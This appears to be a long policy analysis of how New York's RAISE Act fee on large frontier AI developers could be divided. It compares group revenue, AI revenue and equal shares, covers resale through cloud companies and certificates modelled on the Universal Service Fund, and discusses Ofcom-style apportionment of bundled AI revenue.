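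Section 1428 of the Act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and "paying the required share". DFS must charge developers "in pro rata shares" for the direct and indirect costs of administering the law.

"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the Act does not specify what the shares are proportional to. It could be group revenue, AI revenue, revenue from New York, the number of frontier models or the hours officials spend on each company. DFS might even argue that equal shares are pro rata, with each developer counting as one.

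The rest of the Act gives only weak clues. Its only revenue figure is the group revenue used for the $500 million threshold, so that is the obvious measure to use. But the disclosure statement must cover a developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not its revenue, and it would have been natural to ask for revenue there if the legislature had wanted a revenue-based fee. The office could still choose either kind of revenue, because it can add questions to the statement and has a general power to make rules.

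EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), published eight days after the portal opened, reported that large developers must pay assessments but gave no formula or amount. The Act sets no deadline for a formula. A developer preparing its 2027 budget therefore knows it will have to pay but has little basis for estimating how much.

Smaller frontier developers do not pay the assessment, although they too must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The large developers will cover the cost of reading those reports. It is less clear whether they will also pay for the attorney general's new AI enforcement unit, because the assessment covers the cost of "administering the obligations" in the Act, and that phrase does not naturally describe suing companies that breach them.

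If a developer does not pay on time, the Act allows the office, after a hearing, to levy an amount equal to the assessments owed. This may mean a penalty on top of the debt, or only the debt itself. Either way, the bar on operating in New York is the stronger deterrent.

A federal challenge in court might also end the assessment before anyone pays it. The law firm Jones Walker noted that President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the first version of the law.

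### How New York charges other industries

DFS already recovers its costs from the industries it supervises, and it uses a different measure for almost every one.

| Industry | Measure |
|---|---|
| Insurers | Premiums on New York risks |
| Banks and other deposit-takers | Total assets |
| Mortgage firms | Gross revenue from New York operations |
| Licensed lenders | New York assets |
| Budget planners, who help people manage debts | Number of New York customers |
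| Virtual currency firms | Size tiers and equal shares |

For insurers, New York's legislature chose the measure itself. Section 206 of the state's Financial Services Law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*, divides costs "pro rata" in proportion to the gross premiums each insurer receives for covering people and property in the state. The RAISE Act also uses "pro rata" but does not specify what the shares should be proportional to.

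For banks and virtual currency firms, section 206 lets DFS set any proportions it considers "just and reasonable". The New York State Senate's *Assessments* shows the same wording for pharmacy benefit managers, which run prescription drug plans for insurers and employers. The RAISE Act does not use that phrase. A developer that disliked DFS's formula could argue that the department has less freedom with AI developers than with banks, because the developers' shares must at least be proportional to something.

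The measures in the table for banks, mortgage firms, lenders and budget planners come from *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 3 § 501.2*. DFS uses them for only part of what it charges each firm. It takes the cost of overseeing an industry, subtracts what it charges as supervision and items such as application fees, and divides the rest among firms in proportion to the measure. A bank with 10% of the assets in its group pays 10% of that remainder.

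Every measure of size in the table except banks' total assets counts only in-state activity. Mortgage firms are the closest precedent for a revenue-based fee on AI developers, and they pay based on their New York revenue rather than their groups' total revenue. That counts against using group revenue for AI, though it does not rule it out. DFS might argue that a frontier model poses the same risks wherever its customers live.

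DFS's handling of virtual currency firms is the best guide to how it writes a formula from scratch. DFS had licensed these firms since 2015, but the law had no provision for charging them its general supervision costs until the legislature added one in April 2022, according to Arnold & Porter's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* (2023). DFS published a proposal for comment and adopted it unchanged in April 2023. At that pace, DFS would adopt a formula for AI developers in the spring of 2027, a few months after the law takes effect.

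One of the formula's two parts pays for day-to-day supervision. DFS places each firm in a small, medium or large tier, partly by its number of New York transactions. *NYDFS Virtual Currency Oversight Plan Lacks Clarity* (Cabral, Weed and Castaneda, 2023) explains how DFS calculates the charge for transactions. DFS takes 5%, 15% or 30% of its total supervisory hours, depending on the tier, divides by the number of licensed firms and multiplies by an hourly rate. If it spends 10,000 hours supervising 20 firms, at $150 an hour, a small firm pays for 25 hours, or $3,750, and a large one for 150 hours, or $22,500. A similar charge depends on the assets firms hold for customers.

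The other part covers the remaining costs, including examinations. DFS splits this part evenly, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, so a small firm pays as much of it as a large one.

DFS bills these firms five times a year, with four estimated payments and a final one that corrects for actual costs. The same method would suit AI developers because none of them will have audited accounts for 2026 on 1 January 2027, so any revenue-based bill sent early that year would have to rely on estimates or older figures. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, the correction could be larger than all the earlier payments combined.

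Under Section 206, insurers, banks and virtual currency firms pay the costs that the listed charges do not cover. The section does not list AI developers among the payers. Read on its own, it could leave those three industries paying for AI oversight until developers start to pay for it themselves. The industries would have good reason to complain, which may also push DFS to move faster.

### Splitting $10 million between three developers

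Suppose New York spends $10 million a year overseeing three developers. Firm A belongs to a group with $400 billion in revenue, $20 billion of it from AI. Firm B has $50 billion in revenue and firm C has $2 billion, all of it from AI. Each method below recovers the full cost.

| Method | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $3.33 million | $3.33 million | $3.33 million |
| Group revenue | $8.85 million | $1.11 million | $0.04 million |
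| AI revenue | $2.78 million | $6.94 million | $0.28 million |

Firm A would prefer a fee based on AI revenue, while B and C would prefer one based on group revenue. Equal shares are no firm's best option and are by far the worst for C.

Equal shares are more reasonable than the table suggests, because much of the office's work under the RAISE Act depends on the number of developers, not on their sales. Each large developer files a disclosure statement. Every three months, it normally also sends a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Reading C's summary may take as long as reading A's. But an equal share of $3.33 million is 0.17% of C's revenue and less than 0.001% of A's group revenue. If a fourth developer with revenue of $501 million joined, it would owe $2.5 million, or 0.5% of its revenue, while a company just below the threshold would owe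 nothing.

The virtual currency formula would soften this. Suppose $4 million of the cost is supervision, which DFS charges by hours, and A takes 50% of the hours, B 40% and C 10%. The other $6 million is split evenly. A would pay $4 million, B $3.6 million and C $2.4 million. DFS would need timesheets but no revenue figures.

### Group revenue or AI revenue

If DFS chooses revenue, group revenue is much easier to verify. A listed company publishes an audited total, and DFS could quickly calculate the fee from it. The company also gains nothing by attributing revenue from its AI products to its other products, because both count equally.

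Firm A would pay mostly for businesses that have nothing to do with frontier models. Its $8.85 million fee would be 0.044% of its AI revenue, 20 times the 0.0022% that B and C would pay. If A's AI revenue fell by half and its online shop's revenue rose by the same amount, its fee would stay the same.

Takeovers would also change fees for no good reason. If a retailer with $300 billion of revenue bought firm C, C's fee would rise from about $44,000 to $4 million, even though its models, staff and customers had not changed. Firms A and B would pay less.

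The group can afford to pay, which is a good reason to use group revenue for the threshold, so that a rich parent cannot avoid the law by putting its AI work into a small subsidiary. It is a weaker reason for making the group pay most of the cost, because Firm B, with $50 billion of revenue, can afford its $6.94 million too.

AI revenue fits the purpose better, but someone has to define it and then find it in A's accounts. The definition can change what A pays. Suppose A also earns $30 billion from renting data centres to other AI developers, not counted in the $20 billion. Under a definition as wide as the one in the Sanders bill, A's AI revenue would be $50 billion, the same as B's, and each would pay $4.9 million. The narrower definition is better for a fee that pays for overseeing models, because renting out a data centre does not make A responsible for what another company trains there.

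Even with a narrow definition, A's accountants have to decide how much revenue to count from bundles, advertising and partners' products. If A reported $10 billion instead of $20 billion, its fee would fall to $1.61 million and B's would rise to $8.06 million. If DFS insisted on $40 billion, A would pay $4.35 million. A twofold disagreement in either direction therefore changes A's fee by between $1 million and $2 million.

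That is a serious error, but using group revenue would put A's fee about $6 million above the $2.78 million it would owe on its true AI revenue. A rough estimate of AI revenue would therefore still be fairer than an exact figure for group revenue. The case for group revenue is stronger when most payers are specialist AI developers.

DFS could also follow its own practice with mortgage firms and count only AI revenue from New York. If A and B each earned 5% of their AI revenue in the state and C earned 20%, A would pay $2.56 million, B $6.41 million and C $1.03 million. C's fee would be nearly four times what it would be if based on worldwide AI revenue. This method would address Google's complaint in Britain that a company's sales elsewhere should not affect its share. However, developers would have to work out which product each payment was for and where the customer was, and the location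 could be hard to establish for a company selling through cloud partners. The extra precision is unlikely to justify this work when there is only $10 million to recover.

A sensible compromise would keep group revenue for the threshold but charge the fee on worldwide AI revenue. DFS would treat all of a group's revenue as AI revenue unless the group showed which part was not. Firm A would owe $8.85 million by default and could reduce that to $2.78 million by documenting its non-AI revenue. The company that has the records and benefits from the reduction would do the work, and B and C, which sell only AI, would have nothing to separate.

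New York's penalties would need to be stronger for this to work. By reporting only half its AI revenue, A would save about $1.16 million a year. The Act's penalty for failing to correct false information in a disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. If DFS recovered the missing money and charged only that penalty, A would expect to gain from underreporting unless it thought DFS had at least a three-in-four chance of catching it. The attorney general might add a fine of up to $1 million by treating the false statement as a failure to file a compliant document, but the Act does not clearly allow this.

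## Counting a sale once when a cloud company or partner resells the model

If a bank spends $100 on Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic and Amazon both earn revenue. A regulator that adds up the revenue in the two companies' returns can therefore count more money than the bank spent. The excess depends on their contract and on how each company records the sale.

### How a cloud company sells another company's model

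The customer usually already has an account with the cloud company. The customer picks a model from a menu and connects its software to the cloud company's servers. The cloud company counts the tokens and adds the charge to the customer's monthly bill, often under a contract that covers many other services.

In these sales, Anthropic sets the price and is responsible for delivering the service, as 龙 reports from the draft prospectus. Amazon or Google collects the money and keeps a fee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts cloud marketplaces at 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, gives the same 48% for January to September, but the October filing only has results through June. If the cloud companies still kept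 16 cents of each dollar, as they did in 2025, their fees for the half-year came to about $1.25 billion.

OpenAI is less directly involved in sales of its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where customers contract with Microsoft and Microsoft runs the models in its own data centres. Under the companies' earlier terms, Microsoft passed 20% of the revenue from these sales to OpenAI. The Information has since reported that a revised deal ended both those payments and Azure's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models.

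OpenAI also makes a separate payment to Microsoft. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* reported that, under the earlier terms, OpenAI gave Microsoft 20% of its own revenue. So when a customer bought directly from OpenAI for $100, Microsoft received $20 without selling anything. Microsoft's accounts include Azure in a larger cloud business and have no separate line for OpenAI's models, so outsiders cannot use them to work out the size of either payment.

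### Principal and agent

Accountants decide which company reports the full price of a sale by identifying the principal and the agent. The principal sells the product as its own and reports the full price (gross reporting), while the agent arranges the sale for someone else and reports only its fee (net reporting). The US revenue standard, ASC 606, and the international one, IFRS 15, use essentially the same test.

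A company starts by identifying exactly what the customer is buying. It is the principal if it controls that product or service before the customer receives it. Control is hard to observe in a service that exists only while a computer is answering a request, so the standards list three signs of it:

- the company is mainly responsible for delivering what the customer ordered
- it bears the risk of unsold stock
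- it can set the price

No single sign decides which company is the principal, and collecting the customer's money isn't one of the signs. The standard-setters dropped credit risk, the danger that a customer won't pay, from the list in 2016. Billing Anthropic's customers therefore doesn't make Amazon the principal.

Stock risk helps little in identifying the principal in an AI sale, because tokens are not held in stock. The nearest equivalent is the risk that a company won't use computing capacity it has paid for in advance. The answer depends mostly on who sets the price and who is responsible for the service, and on both counts Anthropic has a good case for calling itself the principal. Microsoft has a similarly good case on Azure, where it contracts with the customer and runs the model. OpenAI is then more a supplier to Microsoft than an agent, but in either role it reports what Microsoft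 pays it, not what the customer pays.

Anthropic records the cloud company's cut as an expense. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, said the treatment depends largely on who controls the relationship with the client and is ultimately responsible for delivery. OpenAI reported its own sales before deducting Microsoft's 20%, but counted only its 20% share of Azure sales. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that the Securities and Exchange Commission and large investors would examine Anthropic's classification closely.

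By June 2026, according to a Reuters report that 龙 relays, OpenAI had told investors and staff that gross reporting inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it was the principal and was following established rules. The complaint doesn't hold for 2025, because deducting the cloud companies' fees would have lowered Anthropic's revenue by only $351 million. It fits 2026 better, because at the second quarter's pace, with the same 48% share and 16-cent fee, the difference would be about $3.6 billion a year.

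Under the earlier terms, gross reporting would have added as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's annualised revenue, Semafor reported, citing a person familiar with the numbers. If OpenAI counted 20 cents of each dollar of cloud sales, that implies sales of about $10 billion, of which OpenAI was reporting $2 billion. OpenAI's annualised revenue was then around $25 billion, according to The Decoder, so the change could have raised it by almost a third.

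"Net" revenue can also mean very different things. Anthropic would report $84 of a $100 cloud sale on a net basis, while OpenAI reported $20. This is probably partly because Microsoft paid for the computers that ran OpenAI's models out of its $80. Anthropic pays for much of its computing separately, so some of its $84 has to cover that expense.

### What happens if the regulator accepts both methods

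For the Online Safety Act fee, Ofcom lets a company count revenue gross or net, whichever it normally uses in its accounts. The company doesn't have to keep separate accounts for the fee, and Ofcom can compare the return with audited figures. Under the same rule, a fee on AI developers could count the same sale at different amounts, depending on how the company reports it.

Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model and the cloud company keeps $25, leaving $75 for the developer. If both companies pay the fee on the revenue they report, the total counted is:

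| | Cloud company reports $25 | Cloud company reports $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports $100 | $125 | $200 |
| Developer reports $75 | $100 | $175 |

The total is $125 if both companies treat the developer as the principal and $175 if both treat the cloud company as the principal. The other two results occur when the companies disagree, which is possible because each applies the test to its own contracts and has its own auditor. If both believe they control the service, the regulator counts the customer's $100 twice.

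The regulator would still collect only its costs, but companies that sell through others would pay a larger share of them than companies that own the whole sales chain. Google can sell Gemini through its own cloud, where a $100 sale counts once. Suppose customers spend $1 billion on Gemini this way and $1 billion on an independent developer's model, and the regulator has $10 million to recover. If the independent developer sells through a cloud company that acts as principal, Google pays $3.64 million, while the developer and its cloud company pay $6.36 million between them. European governments once had sales taxes with the same flaw, which gave companies a reason to buy their suppliers. They replaced these taxes with value added tax (VAT) from the late 1960s.

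Charging only developers would remove the double counting, but a developer's fee would then depend on who sold its model. A customer's $100 would add $100 to OpenAI's fee base if the customer bought directly, $20 if it bought on Azure under the earlier terms, and nothing if it bought on Azure now. At a tariff of 0.025%, OpenAI would have owed $2.5 million on the full price of $10 billion of Azure sales, or $500,000 on its share under the earlier terms. Under the revised terms, it would owe nothing on the same sales, though just as many people might be using its models.

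Developers are unlikely to change their accounting to get a lower fee. If Anthropic had switched to net reporting for the first half of 2026, it would have saved about $310,000 in fees at that tariff, but it would have had to report $1.25 billion less revenue to investors shortly before selling them shares. However, accepting either method would make companies pay different fees because of contracts they signed for other reasons.

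### Three ways to count the sale once

A regulator could charge the fee only on the final sale, counting what the customer who uses the model pays and ignoring payments between the companies that supply it. If a customer paid $100 for Claude on Amazon's cloud, Anthropic would owe the fee on that $100 and Amazon would owe nothing. If a customer paid $100 for GPT on Azure, Microsoft would owe the fee on that $100 and OpenAI would owe nothing.

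Counting only the final sale requires a way to tell which sale is final. A bank that uses Claude to sort its documents is clearly a final customer, unlike a company that sells programmers access to Claude. A law firm that drafts a contract with Claude and bills its client for an hour's work is harder to classify. One workable test is whether the buyer's own customers pay to use the model themselves. The law firm's client doesn't, so the firm's payment to Anthropic would be the final sale.

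The bigger weakness is that the law may not cover the final seller. Microsoft trains its own models and might owe a developers' fee anyway, but a reseller that has never trained one probably would not. The developer and the reseller could then both leave out the revenue, the developer because its sale was not the final one and the reseller because it is not a developer.

Charging each company on what it keeps avoids this. Each payer would start with its revenue from the model and subtract what it passed to other payers. The developer would pay on $75 and the cloud company on $25, whichever of them the accounts treated as the principal. VAT works in much the same way.

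The difficulty is deciding what a company may subtract. Anthropic pays Amazon a fee for selling Claude and also rents computers from it. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud from May 2026 to April 2036, according to EconoTimes, or about $11 billion a year. If developers could subtract such rent, the base might almost vanish. Rijo reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were 251% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and still 48% in the second quarter of 2026. The regulator would do better to let developers deduct only the fees they pay to resellers, and to exclude the rent from the cloud company's base.

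The companies could then relabel some of the rent as a resale fee. They have enough dealings with each other to do so. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of one class of its non-voting shares as mainly strategic business partners, and Google has an option to buy up to $10 billion of that class. But relabelling would gain them little. If Amazon raised its resale fee by $10 and cut the rent by $10, Anthropic's base would drop from $75 to $65 and Amazon's would rise from $25 to $35. Together they would still owe the revenue-based fee on $100. Relabelling would work only if the reseller did not owe the revenue-based fee, so the law should allow deductions only for payments to companies that owe it.

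The remaining option is to exempt wholesale sales when the buyer certifies that it will pay the fee. If the cloud company buys access for $75, sells it for $100 and certifies that it will pay the fee on the $100, the developer can leave out its $75. Without a certificate, the developer pays the fee on the $75. Unlike charging only the final sale, this prevents a sale from being left off both companies' returns because each expects the other to report it.

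An exemption limited to companies that buy access wholesale would miss Amazon's fee for selling Claude, because in that arrangement Anthropic sells to the customer and pays Amazon for its help. The regulator would therefore count both Anthropic's $100 and Amazon's fee. The exemption would also need to cover selling fees when the developer certifies that it has counted the full price.

| Method | Developer is principal | Cloud company is principal |
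|---|---|---|
| Revenue as reported | $100 + $25 = $125 | $75 + $100 = $175 |
| Final sale only | $100 + $0 = $100 | $0 + $100 = $100 |
| What each company keeps | $75 + $25 = $100 | $75 + $25 = $100 |
| Certificates, covering selling fees | $100 + $0 = $100 | $0 + $100 = $100 |

Each sum lists the developer's base first. All three methods count the customer's $100 once, but only the method that charges each company on what it keeps gives the developer the same bill in both columns.

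### The Universal Service Fund

American telephone companies have used certificates like these for years. The Universal Service Fund pays for telephone and internet service in rural areas, for people on low incomes, and for schools, libraries and rural health care. Telecoms companies pay the fund a percentage of their interstate and international revenue, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets that percentage every quarter.

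Resale was a problem from the start because many telephone companies sold capacity on another company's network. In 1996 a board of federal and state regulators recommended charging each company on its revenue minus its payments to other carriers. In 1997 the FCC decided instead to charge companies only on their revenue from end users, meaning customers that do not resell the service. Either method would have avoided charging the same money twice, but the FCC considered its own easier to run.

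Each year a wholesaler reports its revenue from resellers and from end users separately on a standard form. It owes nothing on sales to a reseller if it reasonably expects the reseller to contribute. Wholesalers usually show this by collecting a signed certificate every year and checking the buyer against the FCC's public list of contributors. If the buyer later turns out not to qualify, the FCC pursues the buyer and not the wholesaler that followed these steps.

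A reseller whose contribution for the year would be under $10,000 does not have to pay, and its supplier must treat it as an end user. The fund therefore collects on the wholesale price and loses only the contribution on the reseller's markup. An AI fee with a high threshold would need the same rule. If a reseller below the threshold buys access for $75 and sells it for $100, the developer should pay the fee on $75.

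Under the FCC's system, some wholesalers failed to collect the certificates meant to prevent double charging, or let them lapse. Auditors then reclassified the sales as end-user revenue and charged the wholesaler, even though the reseller might already have paid on the same service.

Certificates could also cover too much. A company might buy one line to provide telephone service, which counted towards the fund, and an identical line to provide internet access, which generally did not. If it certified only that it was a reseller, its supplier would exempt both lines, and nobody would pay on the internet line. In 2012 the FCC told companies to certify service by service. The same problem could easily arise with AI, because a software company may buy tokens both for a product it sells and for its own programmers. Only the first purchase is wholesale, so its certificate should give the amount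 or share that it resells.

A problem that certificates did not cause did more damage to the fund. Customers moved from telephone calls to internet access, and the FCC left most internet revenue out of the base. The fee percentage rose from under 6% in 2000 to more than 35% in 2025. The base for an AI fee on "access to models" could shrink in the same way if developers began selling finished work, such as completed tax returns, and the law did not treat that as access.

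The high rate also makes cheating much more tempting than an AI fee would. A false certificate on $100 million of purchases avoids $36 million at a rate of 36%, but only $25,000 at 0.025%. An AI regulator could and should therefore use lighter checks than the FCC does, because little fee revenue would be at stake on most contracts.

### Which method suits cloud sales

Certificates are the best choice if cloud companies owe the fee as well as developers. A few cloud companies account for most resale, so a regulator would have few certificates to read, and neither the developer nor the cloud company would have to disclose how they split the price. The developer's fee would still vary with the type of contract, but the customer's payment would be counted once, and one of the two companies would be responsible for the fee on it.

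The regulator would need certificates that name both companies, because public filings are a poor substitute. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships with suppliers, investors and companies hosting its computing. Both sides named the relationship in only four cases. Google was not one of the four, although it invests in Anthropic, rents it computers and sells its models. The comparison did not cover resale specifically, but a regulator trying to match wholesale buyers and sellers from public documents would probably do no better.

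If the law charges only developers, as New York's does, certificates are much less useful, because a cloud company that owes no fee on its sales cannot certify that it will pay one. The simplest fair base is then the amount the developer keeps, which is $84 for Claude in the earlier example, whichever way Anthropic reports the sale. That base fails for OpenAI's models on Azure, because OpenAI now receives no share of those sales. The law would have to make Microsoft liable for the fee or make OpenAI pay it on a price that Microsoft charged and collected. Making Microsoft liable is better, because Microsoft has the records and the money.

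### Partners that build the model into their own products

Partners such as makers of coding tools raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a programmer pays $20 a month for a tool, and the tool's maker spends $12 of it on tokens from a developer. If both companies pay the fee on reported revenue, the regulator counts $32. If the maker gives the developer a certificate, the regulator counts $20. If the maker is too small to owe the fee, the regulator counts the developer's $12. The maker of a tool that uses several developers' models would give each developer a certificate.

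A partner may sell at a loss, as fast-growing software companies sometimes do. If the programmer uses $25 of tokens on a $20 subscription, a certificate lowers the amount counted from $25 to $20. If the regulator instead charges each company on what it keeps, the developer's base is $25 and the partner's is minus $5. The regulator would then have to let the partner carry the $5 loss forward or set its base at zero. Setting it at zero would bring the total back to $25, but that is good enough for a fee of a fraction of a cent.

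Most of these resales may be easy to find. McEachran reports that Anthropic's five biggest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in 2026, and that none accounted for more than 10%. If all five were resellers, which nobody outside the companies can confirm, five certificates would be enough to determine how to count about a quarter of Anthropic's sales.

A flat licence is harder because the partner's payment does not depend on use. The best-known example is Apple's agreement to base its next models on Google's Gemini. The companies' joint announcement gave no price, but Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. The calculations below use that figure. Apple said its AI features would continue to run on its own devices and servers, so Google may not know how often people use them.

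Charging only the final sale works badly here because Apple doesn't sell Gemini separately. It builds the features into phones and computers that people buy for many other reasons. Google's $1 billion would be exempt as a wholesale payment, and Apple would have to estimate how much of an iPhone's price is for AI. If Apple put that amount at zero, neither company would pay a fee.

Under the certificate rule, Apple would not sign a certificate, so Google would treat Apple as the final customer and pay the fee on $1 billion, or $250,000 at 0.025%. Charging each company on what it keeps gives the same result if Apple counts no AI revenue of its own and cannot claim a refund for the licence. In both cases the regulator uses a price that two large companies agreed on, instead of an estimate of what Siri adds to a phone.

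That price may still be a poor guide to the model's value. Google also pays Apple to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, and those payments came to $20 billion in 2022, according to court documents. Google could charge less for the licence in return for a lower search payment, which would reduce its fee without leaving either company worse off. A regulator could ask for both contracts when it reviewed the licence. But the tariff is so low that a $500 million discount would save Google only $125,000 in fees, so the companies would have little reason to arrange their contracts around it.

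Suppose Apple later sold a premium AI subscription that brought in $2 billion a year, and 30% of its use of the licensed model was for subscribers. Apple should certify only 30% of the licence. Google would pay the fee on $700 million and Apple on $2 billion, so the fee would cover $2.7 billion in total. If Apple certified the whole licence, no one would pay the fee on the $700 million that supports its free features. Only Apple could measure the 30%, so Google should be able to rely on Apple's certificate, and Apple should owe the difference if the figure was wrong.

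## Finding the AI share of a bundled product

When a customer pays one price for several products, the invoice doesn't show how much of that price is for AI. A regulator that charges a fee on AI revenue needs a rule for splitting the price, and one reasonable rule can give an AI share several times larger than another.

Companies that pay Ofcom's online safety fee already have to split their revenue between the relevant parts of their services and everything else. An AI regulator could adapt Ofcom's rules by applying them to frontier models instead of those parts. It could also borrow methods from accounting and American telephone regulation.

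### Ofcom's "just and reasonable" rule

The minister told the Lords, in the debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, that a company should apportion revenue only when it cannot attribute it directly. If a company knows which advertisements appeared beside users' videos, it counts the revenue from them directly. Ofcom expects companies to class each type of revenue as wholly, partly or not at all connected with the relevant parts, so only the partly connected revenue needs to be apportioned.

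The company chooses the method, and Ofcom's *Guidance on qualifying worldwide revenue*, finalised in November 2025, requires it to justify that choice.

Ofcom's test, whether the company would have earned the revenue anyway, gives only part of the answer for a bundle. Suppose an office package costs $30 a month with an AI assistant and would cost $24 without one. At least $6 of the price depends on the assistant, and so does the whole $30 from any customer who would otherwise have cancelled. The test is less helpful when nobody would buy either the software or the assistant without the other. All the revenue then depends on each of them, and the company still has to divide it.

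Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted guidance on qualifying worldwide revenue* lists the final guidance's six principles for the calculation: completeness, accuracy, causality, objectivity, consistency and transparency. Deloitte (2025) explained what they meant in the draft published that summer. Causality means that each part's share should reflect how much it contributed to the revenue. Objectivity means that the company should not make assumptions that unjustly benefit it, and consistency means that it should not use a different method for each product without good reason.

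Ofcom did not rank the principles in the draft, and they can conflict. A company may know to the dollar what its assistant costs to run but have only a rough idea of how many subscribers stay because of it. Splitting revenue by cost would then be more accurate, but splitting it by customers' reasons for paying would better satisfy the causality principle.

Ofcom's draft guidance grouped the methods into four types, broadly in order of suitability: usage, advertising, cost, and apportionments that the company already makes for other purposes. Ofcom says the list of methods in the final guidance is not exhaustive, so a company may use another method if it can defend it.

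An example in Ofcom's first consultation, the 2024 *Online safety fees and penalties*, shows how the methods compare. A music service includes a chat feature where subscribers discuss songs, and only the chat feature is regulated. The service knows what share of users' time, of its advertising revenue and of its operating costs relates to chat. Ofcom thought that time or advertising revenue could be a reasonable basis for splitting subscription revenue, but that operating costs might not reflect what chat contributed to that revenue.

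Ofcom gave no figures. Suppose the service earns £500 million from subscriptions, and chat accounts for 8% of users' time, 3% of advertising revenue and 15% of costs. The regulated share would be £40 million by time, £15 million by advertising and £75 million by cost. Ofcom would probably accept either the time or the advertising figure, although the first is more than twice the second.

### One subscription, four answers

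The same thing happens with AI. Suppose ten million subscribers pay $30 a month, or $3.6 billion a year in total, for software that cost $24 a month before the company added an AI assistant. The company also sells the assistant alone for $20 a month. AI makes up 40% of the cost of providing the package and 10% of the time people spend using it.

| Method | AI share of the price | AI revenue a year | Fee at 0.025% |
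|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone price | $20 ÷ ($24 + $20) = 45.5% | $1.64 billion | $409,000 |
| Cost | 40% | $1.44 billion | $360,000 |
| Price rise | $6 ÷ $30 = 20% | $720 million | $180,000 |
| Usage | 10% | $360 million | $90,000 |

The highest estimate is about four and a half times the lowest, but the two fees differ by only about $320,000, less than 0.01% of the company's revenue from the product. The choice of method matters much more if the law applies only to companies with at least $500 million of AI revenue, because splitting revenue by usage is the only one of these methods that would put the company below that threshold.

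### Usage and advertising

To split revenue by usage, a company needs records of what its customers do. Pinsent Masons' *Online Safety Act fees and penalties to set by reference to revenue* (2025) quotes Ofcom's view in the draft that, where suitable data exists, a split based on usage is likely to be "preferable to one based on costs". Usage at least shows what subscribers do with the product they paid for. It seems right that a company whose customers ignore its assistant would report little AI revenue.

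Choosing what to count is difficult. An assistant that drafts a letter in ten seconds may save twenty minutes of typing, so a split by time gives a better assistant a smaller share. If subscribers used the assistant for 10% of their time but on 30% of their documents, AI revenue would be $360 million by time and $1.08 billion by documents. Counting automatic summaries that nobody asked for would raise the document-based figure further.

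A company free to choose the unit for measuring usage would normally choose time. Measuring time favours companies that add AI to a large existing product, because their customers spend most of the day in the older parts of it. Specialist developers would then pay a larger share of the regulator's costs, because all their revenue counts however the others measure usage. An AI regulator should therefore choose the unit itself. Counting the subscribers who use the assistant in a typical week might be a fair compromise, although it treats someone who asks one question the same as someone who uses it all day.

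A split by advertising requires advertising revenue figures for each place where advertisements appear. It uses advertisers' spending as a measure of how valuable each part of a service is, and applies the same proportions to subscription revenue. This suits the music service, where both parts carry advertisements. It would not work for office software without advertisements, and it would understate AI revenue if a company kept its assistant free of them. For example, if a video service earned 2% of its advertising revenue from its assistant, only 2% of its subscription revenue would count as AI revenue, even if many people subscribed mainly for the assistant.

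### Cost and existing apportionments

Splitting revenue by cost is attractive because companies usually know what they spend on computing power, but it tends to overstate AI revenue in a bundle with established software. The company wrote most of that software years ago and can supply it to another customer for very little, while every request to the AI assistant adds computing costs.

A simple split by cost also gives AI a share of the profit on the older software. Suppose the $30 package costs $18 a month to provide, and AI accounts for $7.20 of that, or 40%. The simple split counts 40% of the price, or $12, as AI revenue. If the regulator instead counted the $7.20 plus a 20% return, AI revenue would be $8.64 per subscriber a month, and the annual total would fall from $1.44 billion to $1.04 billion.

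Ofcom has proposed a calculation of the second kind for determining a company's QWR itself, which it can do if the company does not report a figure or Ofcom disagrees with it. Pinsent Masons reports that the draft allowed Ofcom either to look at the revenue of similar services that companies sell on their own, or to estimate the cost of the relevant parts and add a commercial return.

Either version rewards companies with low computing costs. If the AI cost in the example halved to $3.60, the assistant would make up 25% of the package's cost and AI revenue would drop to $900 million, even though customers received the same service for the same price. A company that designs its own chips would therefore report less AI revenue than a rival that rents computers at market prices. The regulator would also have to decide whether to include the costs of training the model. If it included them, a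 developer could report much more AI revenue in a year when it trained a new model, without selling any more.

The last of Ofcom's families relies on a split the company has already made, perhaps for its management accounts or to pay sales staff. The data is easy to obtain, and the company probably did not choose the split to reduce its fee. The split may still be unsuitable. For example, a group that divides revenue between subsidiaries for tax purposes has reasons to put revenue in one country that are unrelated to what customers value.

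Microsoft asked Ofcom to go further and let companies split revenue only as finely as their financial records do, as Ofcom had allowed in an information request in March 2024. In its response to the first consultation, Microsoft pointed out that many companies combine regulated and unregulated revenue in those records, using systems they have customised at great expense.

That would save work, but it would let a company's bookkeeping determine how much AI revenue it reported. A company that recorded office software and its AI assistant on one line would have no AI figure to report. Ofcom now expects companies to split a regulated service's revenue between relevant and other parts, or explain why they cannot. An AI regulator should do the same, and use its own estimate if the explanation is poor.

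### Standalone prices

Under ASC 606 and IFRS 15, the accounting standards for revenue that also cover the distinction between principals and agents, a company splits a contract's price among its distinct parts in proportion to what each would sell for alone. In the subscription example, the software and the assistant would cost $44 separately, so the bundle gives a discount of $14. The assistant's separate price of $20 is 45.5% of the $44 total, so its share of the discount is also 45.5%, or $6.36. That leaves $13.64 of AI revenue per subscriber each month.

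If a company doesn't sell part of a bundle separately, it estimates that part's price. It can look at what competitors charge or add a margin to its expected cost. In limited cases, it can subtract the known prices of the other parts from the bundle's total price and use the remainder.

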